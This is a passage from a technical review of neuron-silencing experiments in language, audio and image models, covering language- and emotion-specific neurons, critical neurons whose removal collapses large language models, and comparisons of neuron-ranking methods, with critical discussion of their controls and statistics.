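Scores in each language fall most when that language's own neurons are silenced, but sometimes the margin is small. Silencing the French neurons lowers the score for French answers by 1.69 points, and silencing the Spanish neurons lowers it by 1.62. The two sets seem to support something that French and Spanish have in common more than they support either language alone. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters that the two writing systems share.

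Silencing random neurons did almost no harm, but the random set may not be a close match for the selected sets. About 7,000 of the 23,000 selected neurons are in the second of the model's 80 layers. If a typical language's 5,000 neurons follow the same pattern, around 1,500 of them are in that layer, compared with about 60 for a random set of the same size. Tang and colleagues do not describe matching the random neurons by layer. The differences between languages are better evidence of specificity, because most of the languages' sets are similar in size and come from the same ranking.

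In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy score to 21 languages and also found that related languages share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. They found language neurons mostly in the later layers and few in the early ones, whereas Tang and colleagues had found them mainly in the first and last layers.

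### Effects on downstream tasks

A model whose perplexity rises in one language may still be able to perform tasks in it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained two models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, with and without each language's neurons. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question about a passage, and the score here is the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly.

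| Model and language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, silenced | XQuAD, intact | XQuAD, silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero does not significantly degrade task performance. That is true of XNLI, where no language lost more than 1.5 points, but not of XQuAD. In Chinese, which they tested only on XQuAD, the score fell from 56 to 33 in Llama 3.1 and from 47 to 14 in Mistral Nemo.

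The two tasks may differ because XNLI only requires choosing one of three labels, while XQuAD requires the exact words of an answer. A model that has partly lost the ability to produce Hindi could still recognise a contradiction between two Hindi sentences. This would fit an example from Tang and colleagues, in which LLaMA-2 70B, with its Simplified Chinese neurons silenced, answered a question in a jumble of Traditional Chinese and English.

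Mondal and colleagues' tables include no random sets for comparison, but they do include neurons ranked by their strongest activations. These neurons hardly overlapped with the ones selected by entropy. Silencing them lowered the XQuAD score by 5 points in one case and by no more than 1 point in the other five. If the sets were similar in size, the larger losses came from silencing the neurons selected by entropy, not from silencing in general.

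Language neurons also affect which language a model writes in. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of the 21 languages and tried to make it answer in another language. Adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons worked in 43 percent of cases. Also silencing the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55 percent. In a separate test, they silenced the neurons of one widely used language after another, and the model switched to the next most probable language. Some of the apparent effect of silencing a class's neurons is therefore a shift towards the next most probable class.

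Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that suppressing culture neurons lowered performance on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30 percent but left general language understanding largely intact. Neurons specific to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures, much as the Spanish neurons supported French.

### Silencing shared neurons in an audio model

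Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied the entropy score to a model trained to predict hidden parts of unlabeled sound recordings. The model has 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. A simple classifier on top of it assigns labels such as music genres or emotions.

Kawamura and colleagues exclude the 5 percent of neurons that are least active, keep those with the lowest entropy (1 percent for most tasks), and assign a neuron to a class if its firing rate for that class is in the top 5 percent. Many of the selected neurons seem to respond to properties of sound that several classes share. For example, the neurons for coughs in one collection of recordings overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in a second collection than with the neurons for coughs in the second.

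Kawamura and colleagues silenced neurons that belonged to two classes. In recordings of acted speech, 22 neurons belonged to both anger and happiness. Silencing them lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Anger and happiness are both high-arousal emotions, so these neurons may detect agitated speech. Because the researchers silenced only shared neurons, the test can't show whether the model has neurons for anger alone.

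The music test is harder to interpret. Silencing the 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop. The model had recognised every classical and jazz clip before silencing, and Kawamura and colleagues mention no loss on either genre in their discussion. They suggest the model had relied too heavily on these neurons and that silencing them corrected some earlier errors.

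Silencing neurons can raise accuracy on another class even when they do support the class they were chosen for. Suppose the classifier scores a country clip 3.2 for jazz and 3.0 for country, and so labels it jazz. If the chosen neurons add 0.5 to the jazz score, silencing them lowers it to 2.7, and the clip is correctly labelled country. A typical jazz clip that scores 6 for jazz and 2 for country drops to 5.5 for jazz and keeps its label. Accuracy on country rises while accuracy on jazz stays at 100 percent.

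But the same gain would occur if the neurons contributed nothing to recognising jazz and only lowered the country score on country clips. The scores could distinguish these explanations. If the neurons support jazz, silencing them should lower the jazz score on jazz clips, and the corrected country clips should be ones that the model had mistaken for jazz or classical. Accuracy can't show a drop in the jazz score as long as jazz still scores highest. The gains could also amount to only a few clips, because the collection has 100 clips per genre and each test clip accounts for at least 1 percentage point of its genre's accuracy.

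Silencing 26 random neurons had no effect on the music test, and silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects on the emotion test. These controls make it less likely that silencing any similar number of neurons would have produced the same results. The comparison is weak, though, because 26 neurons are only 0.07 percent of the network, and most random sets of that size would probably do nothing. Kawamura and colleagues also don't report repeating the random draw. If the selected neurons were no more important than random ones, they would still do more harm than a single random set about half the time. Compared with 19 random sets, they would do the most harm only 5 percent of the time.

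Even a repeated random control would show only that the selected neurons are unusually influential. To test whether they matter specifically to anger and happiness, it is better to compare them with a set chosen in the same way for two other emotions, such as fear and sadness. Silencing that set should harm fear and sadness and spare anger and happiness.

### Entropy against other activation scores

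In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) made this kind of comparison for every emotion. They used three collections of emotional speech to study three models that take in speech and produce text. They ranked neurons by firing rates on examples the models got right, silenced the top 0.5 percent for one emotion, and tested the models on separate recordings.

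They compared four scores. Firing rate is how often a neuron fires for the emotion. Entropy is the score described above, with each neuron assigned to an emotion by its firing rates. Deviation is the absolute difference between a neuron's rate for the emotion and its average rate over all emotions. Margin is the gap between a neuron's highest and second-highest rates, the same idea as the score that worked well for cultures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the emotion the neurons were chosen for and then on the other emotions.

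| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Silencing random sets of neurons changed accuracy by at most about half a point, averaged over five draws. Zhao and colleagues did not match these sets by layer in the main experiment, but they report that matched sets gave similar results in a pilot.

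In Audio Flamingo 3, silencing the neurons ranked highest by firing rate did by far the most damage, and did it equally to all emotions. The neurons that fire most often are probably much the same for every emotion, so this works more like a global ranking than a class ranking. Silencing the neurons ranked highest by deviation or margin did less than half as much damage to the target emotion but almost none to the others, which is much better evidence that some neurons are specific to one emotion.

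The entropy score failed in two of the three models, although it had worked for languages. One likely reason is that it had no activity filter, since Zhao and colleagues don't describe one, so the lowest entropies may belong to neurons like Q, which fire too little to matter. Another is that emotions differ less than languages do. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of the sounds in angry speech and 50 percent in sad speech has nearly maximal entropy, but a score based on differences can still select it.

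Silencing the neurons chosen by the margin score slightly raised accuracy on the other emotions in all three models. The models had to choose one emotion from a list, so a model that no longer answers "anger" picks another emotion, which is sometimes the right one. These changed answers could also hide damage. If silencing the anger neurons lowered accuracy on the other emotions by 2 points and the changed answers raised it by 2, the table would show no change.

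### Neurons that respond to several concepts

In these experiments, silencing the neurons ranked highest for one class often harms other classes because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each serves several purposes. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations.

Haider and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify texts and ranked the neurons in one layer by their mean absolute activation for each class. They then compared the top 30 percent for different classes. The sets for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60 percent of their neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about 30 percent.

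Part of the overlap may come from ranking by mean activation. A neuron with an activation near 20 on every text would top both lists, even though it doesn't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. The entropy score would exclude it from both. High overlap under mean activation explains why silencing the set harms both classes, but it doesn't show that a neuron encodes two concepts.

Haider and colleagues then looked at how activations are distributed within a neuron. For each class, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different classes often have different centres. They proposed silencing only the range that belongs to the target class:

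mean activation for the class ± 2.5 standard deviations

They set a neuron's activation to zero only if it falls inside this range. For example, if a neuron averages 4 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, they silence it only when its activation is between 3 and 5. If a business article gives it an activation of 1, they leave that activation unchanged.

They compared range masking with silencing whole neurons on three sets of texts: news in four categories, messages expressing six emotions, and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over target classes after trimming extreme values.

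| Model and texts | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

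In every row, range masking harmed the target class about as much as silencing whole neurons did, and harmed the other classes less. It was still far from specific in Llama, where the other classes lost between 48 and 66 points. When whole neurons were silenced in Llama, the other emotions lost 69.6 points, which doesn't match the 51.1 points in the paper's comparison of rankings, described earlier, although both silence the same share of the layer.

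Range masking also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole neurons silenced, and to between 7.9 and 8.1 with ranges silenced. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the intact model scored 53 percent. It scored between 50.7 and 52.6 percent with whole neurons silenced, and between 52.6 and 53.5 percent with ranges silenced. Range masking also gave lower perplexity than silencing whole neurons when activations were replaced with values other than zero.

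Range masking does less damage to other classes mostly because of how it works. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers about 99 percent of the target class's activations, so the two methods do almost the same thing on texts of that class. On other texts, range masking silences only the neurons whose activations fall inside the range. Its advantage should therefore be greatest where the classes' activations overlap least, and the results match this. In Llama, 24 percent of the pairwise comparisons between encyclopedia classes showed an overlap of more than three quarters, compared with 42 percent for emotions. Range masking reduced the damage to other classes by 25 points for the encyclopedia entries but by only 10 for the emotions.

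This also makes range masking a poor test of whether the ranking found the right neurons. If a researcher applies it to 300 neurons, texts of the target class lose about 296 of them, while texts of another class might lose only 180. Accuracy on the target class could fall more simply because its texts lose more neurons, even if none of those neurons had anything to do with the class. When Haider and colleagues masked ranges in a very high share of GPT-2's neurons, its accuracy on other classes stayed relatively stable. The ranking hardly matters when so many neurons are masked, so much of the specificity must come from the ranges. Applying range masking to randomly chosen neurons would show how much the ranking adds.

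### When an answer survives silencing

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) ranks neurons for archetypes, which are more abstract than a language or an emotion. An archetype is a pattern of relationships that recurs in many fields, such as a tipping point or a winner-takes-all market. Nordfors argues that Qwen3.8-27B, which has 1.1 million feed-forward neurons, holds each archetype in one set of neurons and the topics it applies to in others.

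In the test, the model reads a short text and names both its pattern and its subject. Silencing the neurons for the tipping point should stop the model from naming the pattern but not the subject, and silencing the neurons for ecology should do the reverse. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 percent of the network.

The controls are stricter than in most of these experiments. The random sets have at least as many neurons in every layer as the selected ones, and silencing them left both answers intact in the cases shown. On ten English texts, silencing another archetype's neurons also left the pattern intact.

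The main weakness is how Nordfors chose the cases. He wrote or commissioned the texts as examples of particular archetypes, ran the test on all of them, and then selected 14 to show.

On most of the texts, silencing the archetype's neurons removed the pattern, while silencing random neurons did not. Nordfors acknowledges that the topic also survived in fewer cases, and the paper shows only those. It gives neither a success rate nor the method used to identify the neurons.

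Some of the selected cases are also less clear than their scores suggest. For a text about an ecosystem that collapses under stress, the model with its tipping-point neurons silenced named the pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect and the subject as "Ecological Nonsense", and said the text's mechanisms do not exist in real ecology. The scoring counts this as keeping the topic, but the model also seems to have understood the text less well. In another case, the intact model described the growth of a preprint server as "network effects", and the silenced model called it a "self-feeding loop". The scoring counts this as losing the winner-takes-all pattern, although the new answer describes much of the same mechanism.

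Nordfors expects people who try the sets on other texts to find answers that survive silencing, and says this shows that the instrument is weak, "which says nothing against the archetype". A surviving answer can't prove that the model lacks the pattern, because each set carries only about half of its archetype's total weight and the remaining neurons may be enough to produce the answer.

It is still evidence about the set. If the model names the tipping point without those 40,000 or more neurons, they were not necessary for naming it in that text. This does not show whether the model represents the archetype somewhere else.

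If a lost answer is evidence for the archetype, a surviving answer must be evidence against it. Suppose the hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and that silencing removes the answer in 80 percent of tests if it is true and in 30 percent if it is false. A lost answer then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 73 percent, and a surviving answer lowers it to 22 percent. Now suppose a less effective silencing method removes the answer in only 40 percent of tests if the hypothesis is true, and still in 30 percent if it is false. A surviving answer then lowers the probability only to 46 percent, but a lost answer raises it only to 57 percent. Excusing the failures because the method is weak therefore also makes the 14 successes much weaker evidence.

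Counting the losses and survivals across all the test texts would allow a fair judgement if the count included the archetype's neurons, the random sets and the sets for other archetypes. Other researchers can do this because Nordfors has released the texts, the neurons and the code.

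## Language models that collapse when a few neurons are silenced

Silencing three well-chosen neurons can leave a language model unable to write readable text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, published in October 2025, reports collapses of this kind in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. By contrast, some answers survived when Nordfors silenced more than 40,000 neurons at a time.

### Finding the critical neurons

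The study ranks neurons by how much their activations change when the experimenters add random noise to the input:

score = average over 100 noisy copies of |activation on the clean text − activation on the noisy copy|

The experimenters then silence neurons in ranking order, adding one at a time, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value, which they count as collapse. They use a single 30-token passage for both ranking and silencing, and test the result on other texts. A neuron here is one output of any component of the model.

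The noise has a standard deviation of 5. In many language models, the numbers that represent a token at the input are far below 1, so noise of this size overwhelms them. The score therefore mostly compares a neuron's activation on a text with its activation on near-random input. That may be why the choice of text hardly matters. In one model, short passages in five languages all led to the same three neurons.

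The table gives results for eight of the 21 models, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
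| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Twelve of the 21 models collapsed after losing five neurons or fewer, and size made no obvious difference. Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a little over three in a 72-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract incorrectly links the larger rise to the 72-billion-parameter model.

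The collapses varied widely in severity. Qwen2.5-32B barely passed the threshold of a tenfold rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text and missed it on a collection of web pages, where perplexity rose from 11 to 94. When the experimenters raised the threshold to a hundredfold, silencing only three neurons was still enough to push Gemma-7B past it, but Qwen2.5-32B required silencing more than 1,000.

The paper also counts over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.29 million feed-forward neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, a model of almost the same size. The number of silenced neurons is therefore more informative than the tiny percentages the paper calculates from it.

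In three models of about 70 billion parameters, the experimenters also silenced up to 1,000 neurons chosen either at random, by activation size, or by gradient size. Silencing these neurons raised perplexity only modestly, whichever method was used to choose them. Most of the critical neurons are in the first and last layers, at the output of the down-projection, the final step of a feed-forward block. The paper doesn't report silencing random neurons from the down-projections of those same layers, which would be the closest comparison.

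The paper also tests components other than the down-projection. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the 100 top-ranked neurons from the earlier steps of the feed-forward blocks raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5. Silencing 1,000 raised it to 498, which the paper describes as mild degradation although it is well past the tenfold threshold. The down-projection is exceptional because silencing four neurons there is enough to cause collapse.

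### Extreme activations and single weights

A feed-forward block expands each token's list of activations into a longer list, and the down-projection converts it back. Each output of the down-projection is a sum:

output j = sum over k of (activation k × weight from k to j)

If one activation and its weight are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum. The block then adds its outputs to a running list of numbers that all later layers use, so one extreme number can persist through most of the network.

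In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced such numbers to single weights, usually in an early layer. They found no more than three of these weights in most models and six in one. The table shows what happened when they set weights to zero in Llama-7B.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.7 |
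| One critical weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| The other 7,000 largest weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Critical weight set to zero, extreme activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The critical weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large activation. It is not the largest weight in the model, so a ranking by weight alone can miss it. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect.

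They conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. But their five unaffected models include Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that this model collapses when 11 neurons are silenced. More likely, the largest weights were the wrong ones to remove.

The extreme activations are almost the same for every text, so *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as biases, fixed numbers that a model adds whatever its input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero severely damages a model, whereas replacing them with their means does little harm.

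The extreme activations also occur at only a few tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) found them in Mistral-7B at the first full stop, or at the special start marker if the text began with one. In later layers, the other tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens with extreme activations. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, so when the other tokens hold little relevant information, a token may put most of its weight on one that always contributes nearly the same thing. Removing the extreme activation would then change what every other token receives.

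### Lost knowledge or a disturbed scale

Normalisation also makes later layers depend on the extreme activations. Before each block, most of these models divide a token's activations by their root mean square, the square root of the average squared activation. One huge activation increases this divisor, which shrinks all the others.

Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, four of them equal to 500 and the rest equal to 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so normalisation turns each ordinary activation into 0.064. Silencing three of the four large ones lowers the root mean square to 7.9, which doubles the normalised value of the ordinary activations. Silencing the fourth lowers it to 1, which makes that value almost 16 times as large as it was before any silencing.

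This could explain why Llama-3.2-1B still works after losing any three of its four critical neurons but collapses after losing all four.

The sign of an activation doesn't affect the root mean square. If the model needs the critical neurons mainly for their size, reversing their signs should do much less harm than silencing them. If they carry detailed knowledge, reversing them should be at least as harmful, because later layers would receive the opposite of the right information. The experimenters multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by various factors, with these effects on perplexity:

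| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (silenced) | 3,850,000 | 21,948 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the signs of the activations did far less damage than silencing the neurons, and halving the activations did hardly any. The sign matters somewhat, since reversing it was enough to push the DeepSeek model past the tenfold threshold. But the results fit the explanation that silencing disturbs scale much better than the explanation that it removes knowledge.

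The results for Llama-7B also suggest that removing the critical weight disrupts the model's processing rather than erasing its knowledge. Restoring one extreme activation recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That activation is the same for every prompt, so it can't have supplied the answers, and the knowledge behind the recovered answers must have remained elsewhere in the model. The other 58 percent of the loss is unexplained, but may come from the critical weight's effect on other tokens.

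Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B. Its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The test counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write one. It evidently kept much of its knowledge of science. The smaller OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to 27.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so this kind of test doesn't always reveal surviving knowledge. The comparison between the two models is uneven, since Yu and colleagues list four critical weights for OLMo-7B and only two for OLMo-1B.

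Some collapsed models do worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3. The silenced Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 1.6 million, so it typically gives the correct token less than a tenth of the probability that uniform guessing would. It assigns high probability to wrong tokens instead, which suggests that something is actively distorting its output.

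*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* argues against an explanation based on scale. The experimenters got the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, with no overflow errors. This rules out rounding as the cause, but not a change in scale, which would look the same at any precision. They also report that the "RMSNorm values" changed by exactly zero in every layer. Since the model's output had changed completely, they may have measured something that silencing cannot alter, such as the fixed weights of the normalisation step.

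A further test removed one normalisation step at a time from Llama-3.2-1B. The model still collapsed when the neurons were silenced, but the other normalisation steps were in place each time. Removing the first step lowered the silenced model's perplexity from 1.6 million to about 67,000, which suggests that normalisation plays some part in the damage.

The comparison of rankings provides a better objection. If extreme activations fully explained the collapse, ranking neurons by activation size should have found the critical neurons, yet silencing the top 1,000 in that ranking did only modest harm. Averaging may have hidden the extreme values, though, because they occur at so few tokens. Checking whether the critical neurons produce the extreme activations would settle this.

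### Why collapse is uninformative about classes

Silencing a few neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters reduced their scores to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered science, mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models scored zero even on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25 percent. They could apparently no longer give a readable answer, as with Llama on the emotion texts.

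The size of each drop depends only on the original score. Silencing the seven neurons took Llama-3.3-70B from 96 percent to zero on the mathematics benchmark MGSM and from 29 percent to zero on GPQA Diamond. Treating these losses as class drops would wrongly suggest that the neurons specialise in mathematics.

The same problem can affect a real class ranking. If the top 100 neurons for a class include a complete critical set, silencing them will destroy the class's accuracy even if the other neurons have nothing to do with that class. Measuring off-class damage or perplexity on ordinary text would reveal this. To find differences between classes, researchers have to silence few enough neurons that the model still works. For example, they could silence two or three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and see which abilities decline first.

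Silencing any one of these four neurons raised perplexity by less than 0.6, so a ranking based on the damage from silencing each neuron alone could miss them, just as it misses duplicates.

### Neurons that recur across models

Critical neurons are extreme cases. Another way to look for globally important neurons is to find those that develop in every training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained GPT-2 Small models. Like Dalvi and colleagues in their cross-model ranking, they looked for neurons whose activations correlate strongly with those of a neuron in another model.

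They computed the correlations over 5 million tokens. As a baseline, they randomly mixed the other model's neurons and found the best match among the mixtures. A neuron counts as universal if its correlation with its best real match exceeds this baseline by more than 0.5. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7 percent of neurons were universal, or roughly 2,100 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

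Silencing the universal neurons raised the model's loss and changed its predicted probabilities much more than silencing non-universal ones. The difference was largest in the first layer. Damage there can spread because every later layer builds on the first, but position alone doesn't explain the result, since silencing non-universal neurons in the same layer did little.

The control is unclear, though. Nandan and colleagues write that silencing all the non-universal neurons produced minimal change, which would mean that GPT-2 works almost normally without 94 percent of its feed-forward neurons. That is hard to believe. They may have silenced only as many non-universal neurons as there are universal ones, but they don't report the number.

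Correlation doesn't depend on the size of activations, so this ranking isn't inherently biased toward neurons with extreme values. It also doesn't measure importance directly. Over 90 percent of universal neurons in the last two layers stayed universal as training continued, the highest rate of any layers, but silencing universal neurons in the first layer did the most harm.

### Immediate and lasting damage

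All these experiments measure performance right after silencing, without retraining the model. The immediate damage shows how much the trained model relies on a neuron or weight, while the damage that remains after retraining shows whether the rest of the model can learn to compensate. The two can be very different, as they were for the VGG-19 filters that Meyes and colleagues removed.

Even a total collapse may be largely reversible. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one critical weight from OLMo-1B and then training a patch for a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without recreating the original weight. This is an informal result from one small model, but it is consistent with the view that most of the model's knowledge survived the deletion.

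Weights that do the most damage when removed are not necessarily good ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7 to 26.3 percent. Training 4,096 random weights from the same kind of layer instead raised it to 64.2 percent, although they ran this control only once.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026) measures both kinds of damage in the image classifiers LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Its units are single weights, although its title refers to neurons. Setting a weight to zero removes one connection, whereas silencing a filter removes all of that filter's output.

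The top 10 percent of weights by absolute size and the top 10 percent by measured damage overlapped by at most about 25 percent. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 10 percent, so large weights are more likely than others to be important, but size predicts importance poorly.

Noise probably lowers the overlap. The test sets contain 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so most of them must tie, and much of their order is random. The experimenters acknowledge that the comparison is more reliable for LeNet-5, which is far smaller.

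As a group, large weights matter more than randomly chosen ones. Adding the same constant to the largest 10 percent of weights in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10 percent.

To measure lasting damage, the experimenters ranked the weights by size, zeroed one tenth at a time, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs while holding the removed weights at zero. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, according to the main text. But the abstract describes a lasting loss of 10 to 20 percent across the experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

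When they divided the top tenth into narrower bands, they found that the damage retraining could not repair in the ResNets came mostly from removing weights near the top 0.1 percent. The networks recovered almost fully from the loss of other bands, so removing a large weight can do serious damage at first that retraining then repairs.

The experimenters caution that removing the largest weights also removes much of a network's capacity to represent anything, so the failure to recover may reflect lost capacity rather than a special role for those weights. This is plausible for the whole top tenth, because its weights make up a greater share of the network's total weight than the same number of weights in any other tenth.

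Lost capacity is a less convincing explanation for the narrow band, because the top 0.1 percent of ResNet-18 is only about 11,000 weights and the network could recover after losing even larger weights. But the paper doesn't estimate how much the results vary between retraining runs, so a few failed runs could have produced the apparent band.

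## A 2026 audit of ranking methods in large language models

Most of the experiments so far silenced the neurons at the top of a ranking. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint from researchers at Lexsi Labs, also tests the bottom, where a good ranking should put neurons the model can do without. The researchers compared seven rankings this way on five language models and found that a method can rank neurons almost identically every time and still be badly wrong about which ones the model needs.

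### Seven rankings and two removal orders

A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that produce one output of a layer. To silence it, the researchers set the row and its bias to zero, and they never retrain the model. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows in its attention and feed-forward layers, and each method ranks all of them in a single list. One ranking is random. The others use these scores:

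- Magnitude is the average absolute weight in the row, so it requires no text.
- Mean activation is the row's average absolute output on sample text.
- Wanda, a score from work on shrinking models, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the products.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's prediction and works backwards through the layers, dividing the credit at each step among the neurons that contributed.
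- Integrated gradients (IG) is the path-based gradient method behind conductance, here with a zero baseline and 16 steps.
- The consensus score is the average of a row's ranks under LRP and IG.

The researchers computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia and tested the models on other passages. They silenced rows in two orders, starting with either the least important or the most important. If the ranking is good, the first order should do little harm and the second should do a lot. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) applied both orders to the pixels of a picture.

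The measure of harm is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln P(correct token))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens.

### Results for LLaMA-3.1-8B

The table shows the results of silencing 30 percent of the rows, or about 413,000. Stability is the Spearman correlation between the ranking from 8 passages and the ranking from all 128. Task accuracy is the average over eight tests of knowledge and reasoning after the least important rows are silenced. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an accuracy of 67.1 percent.

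| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, least important removed | Perplexity, most important removed | Task accuracy, least important removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 38.3 |
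| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 39.2 |

Silencing the rows that mean activation ranked lowest left the model slightly worse than uniform guessing, which has a perplexity of about 128,000. Silencing the same number of rows from the bottom of the IG ranking raised perplexity only to 97.8, and using the consensus ranking raised it even less. Across all rows, mean activation correlates negatively with the attribution scores, at −0.36 for LRP and −0.44 for IG.

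The lowest 30 percent of rows were not dispensable under any of these rankings. Silencing them lowered accuracy by 28 points even with the consensus ranking, and a model that has failed completely still scores about 30 percent on these tasks. With LRP, the model did no better on the tasks than after random silencing, although its perplexity was 900 times lower. Silencing 10 percent of the rows shows more clearly what the model can spare. Accuracy was then 58.4 percent with IG, 58.0 with the consensus ranking, 32.5 with LRP and 31.3 with random rows.

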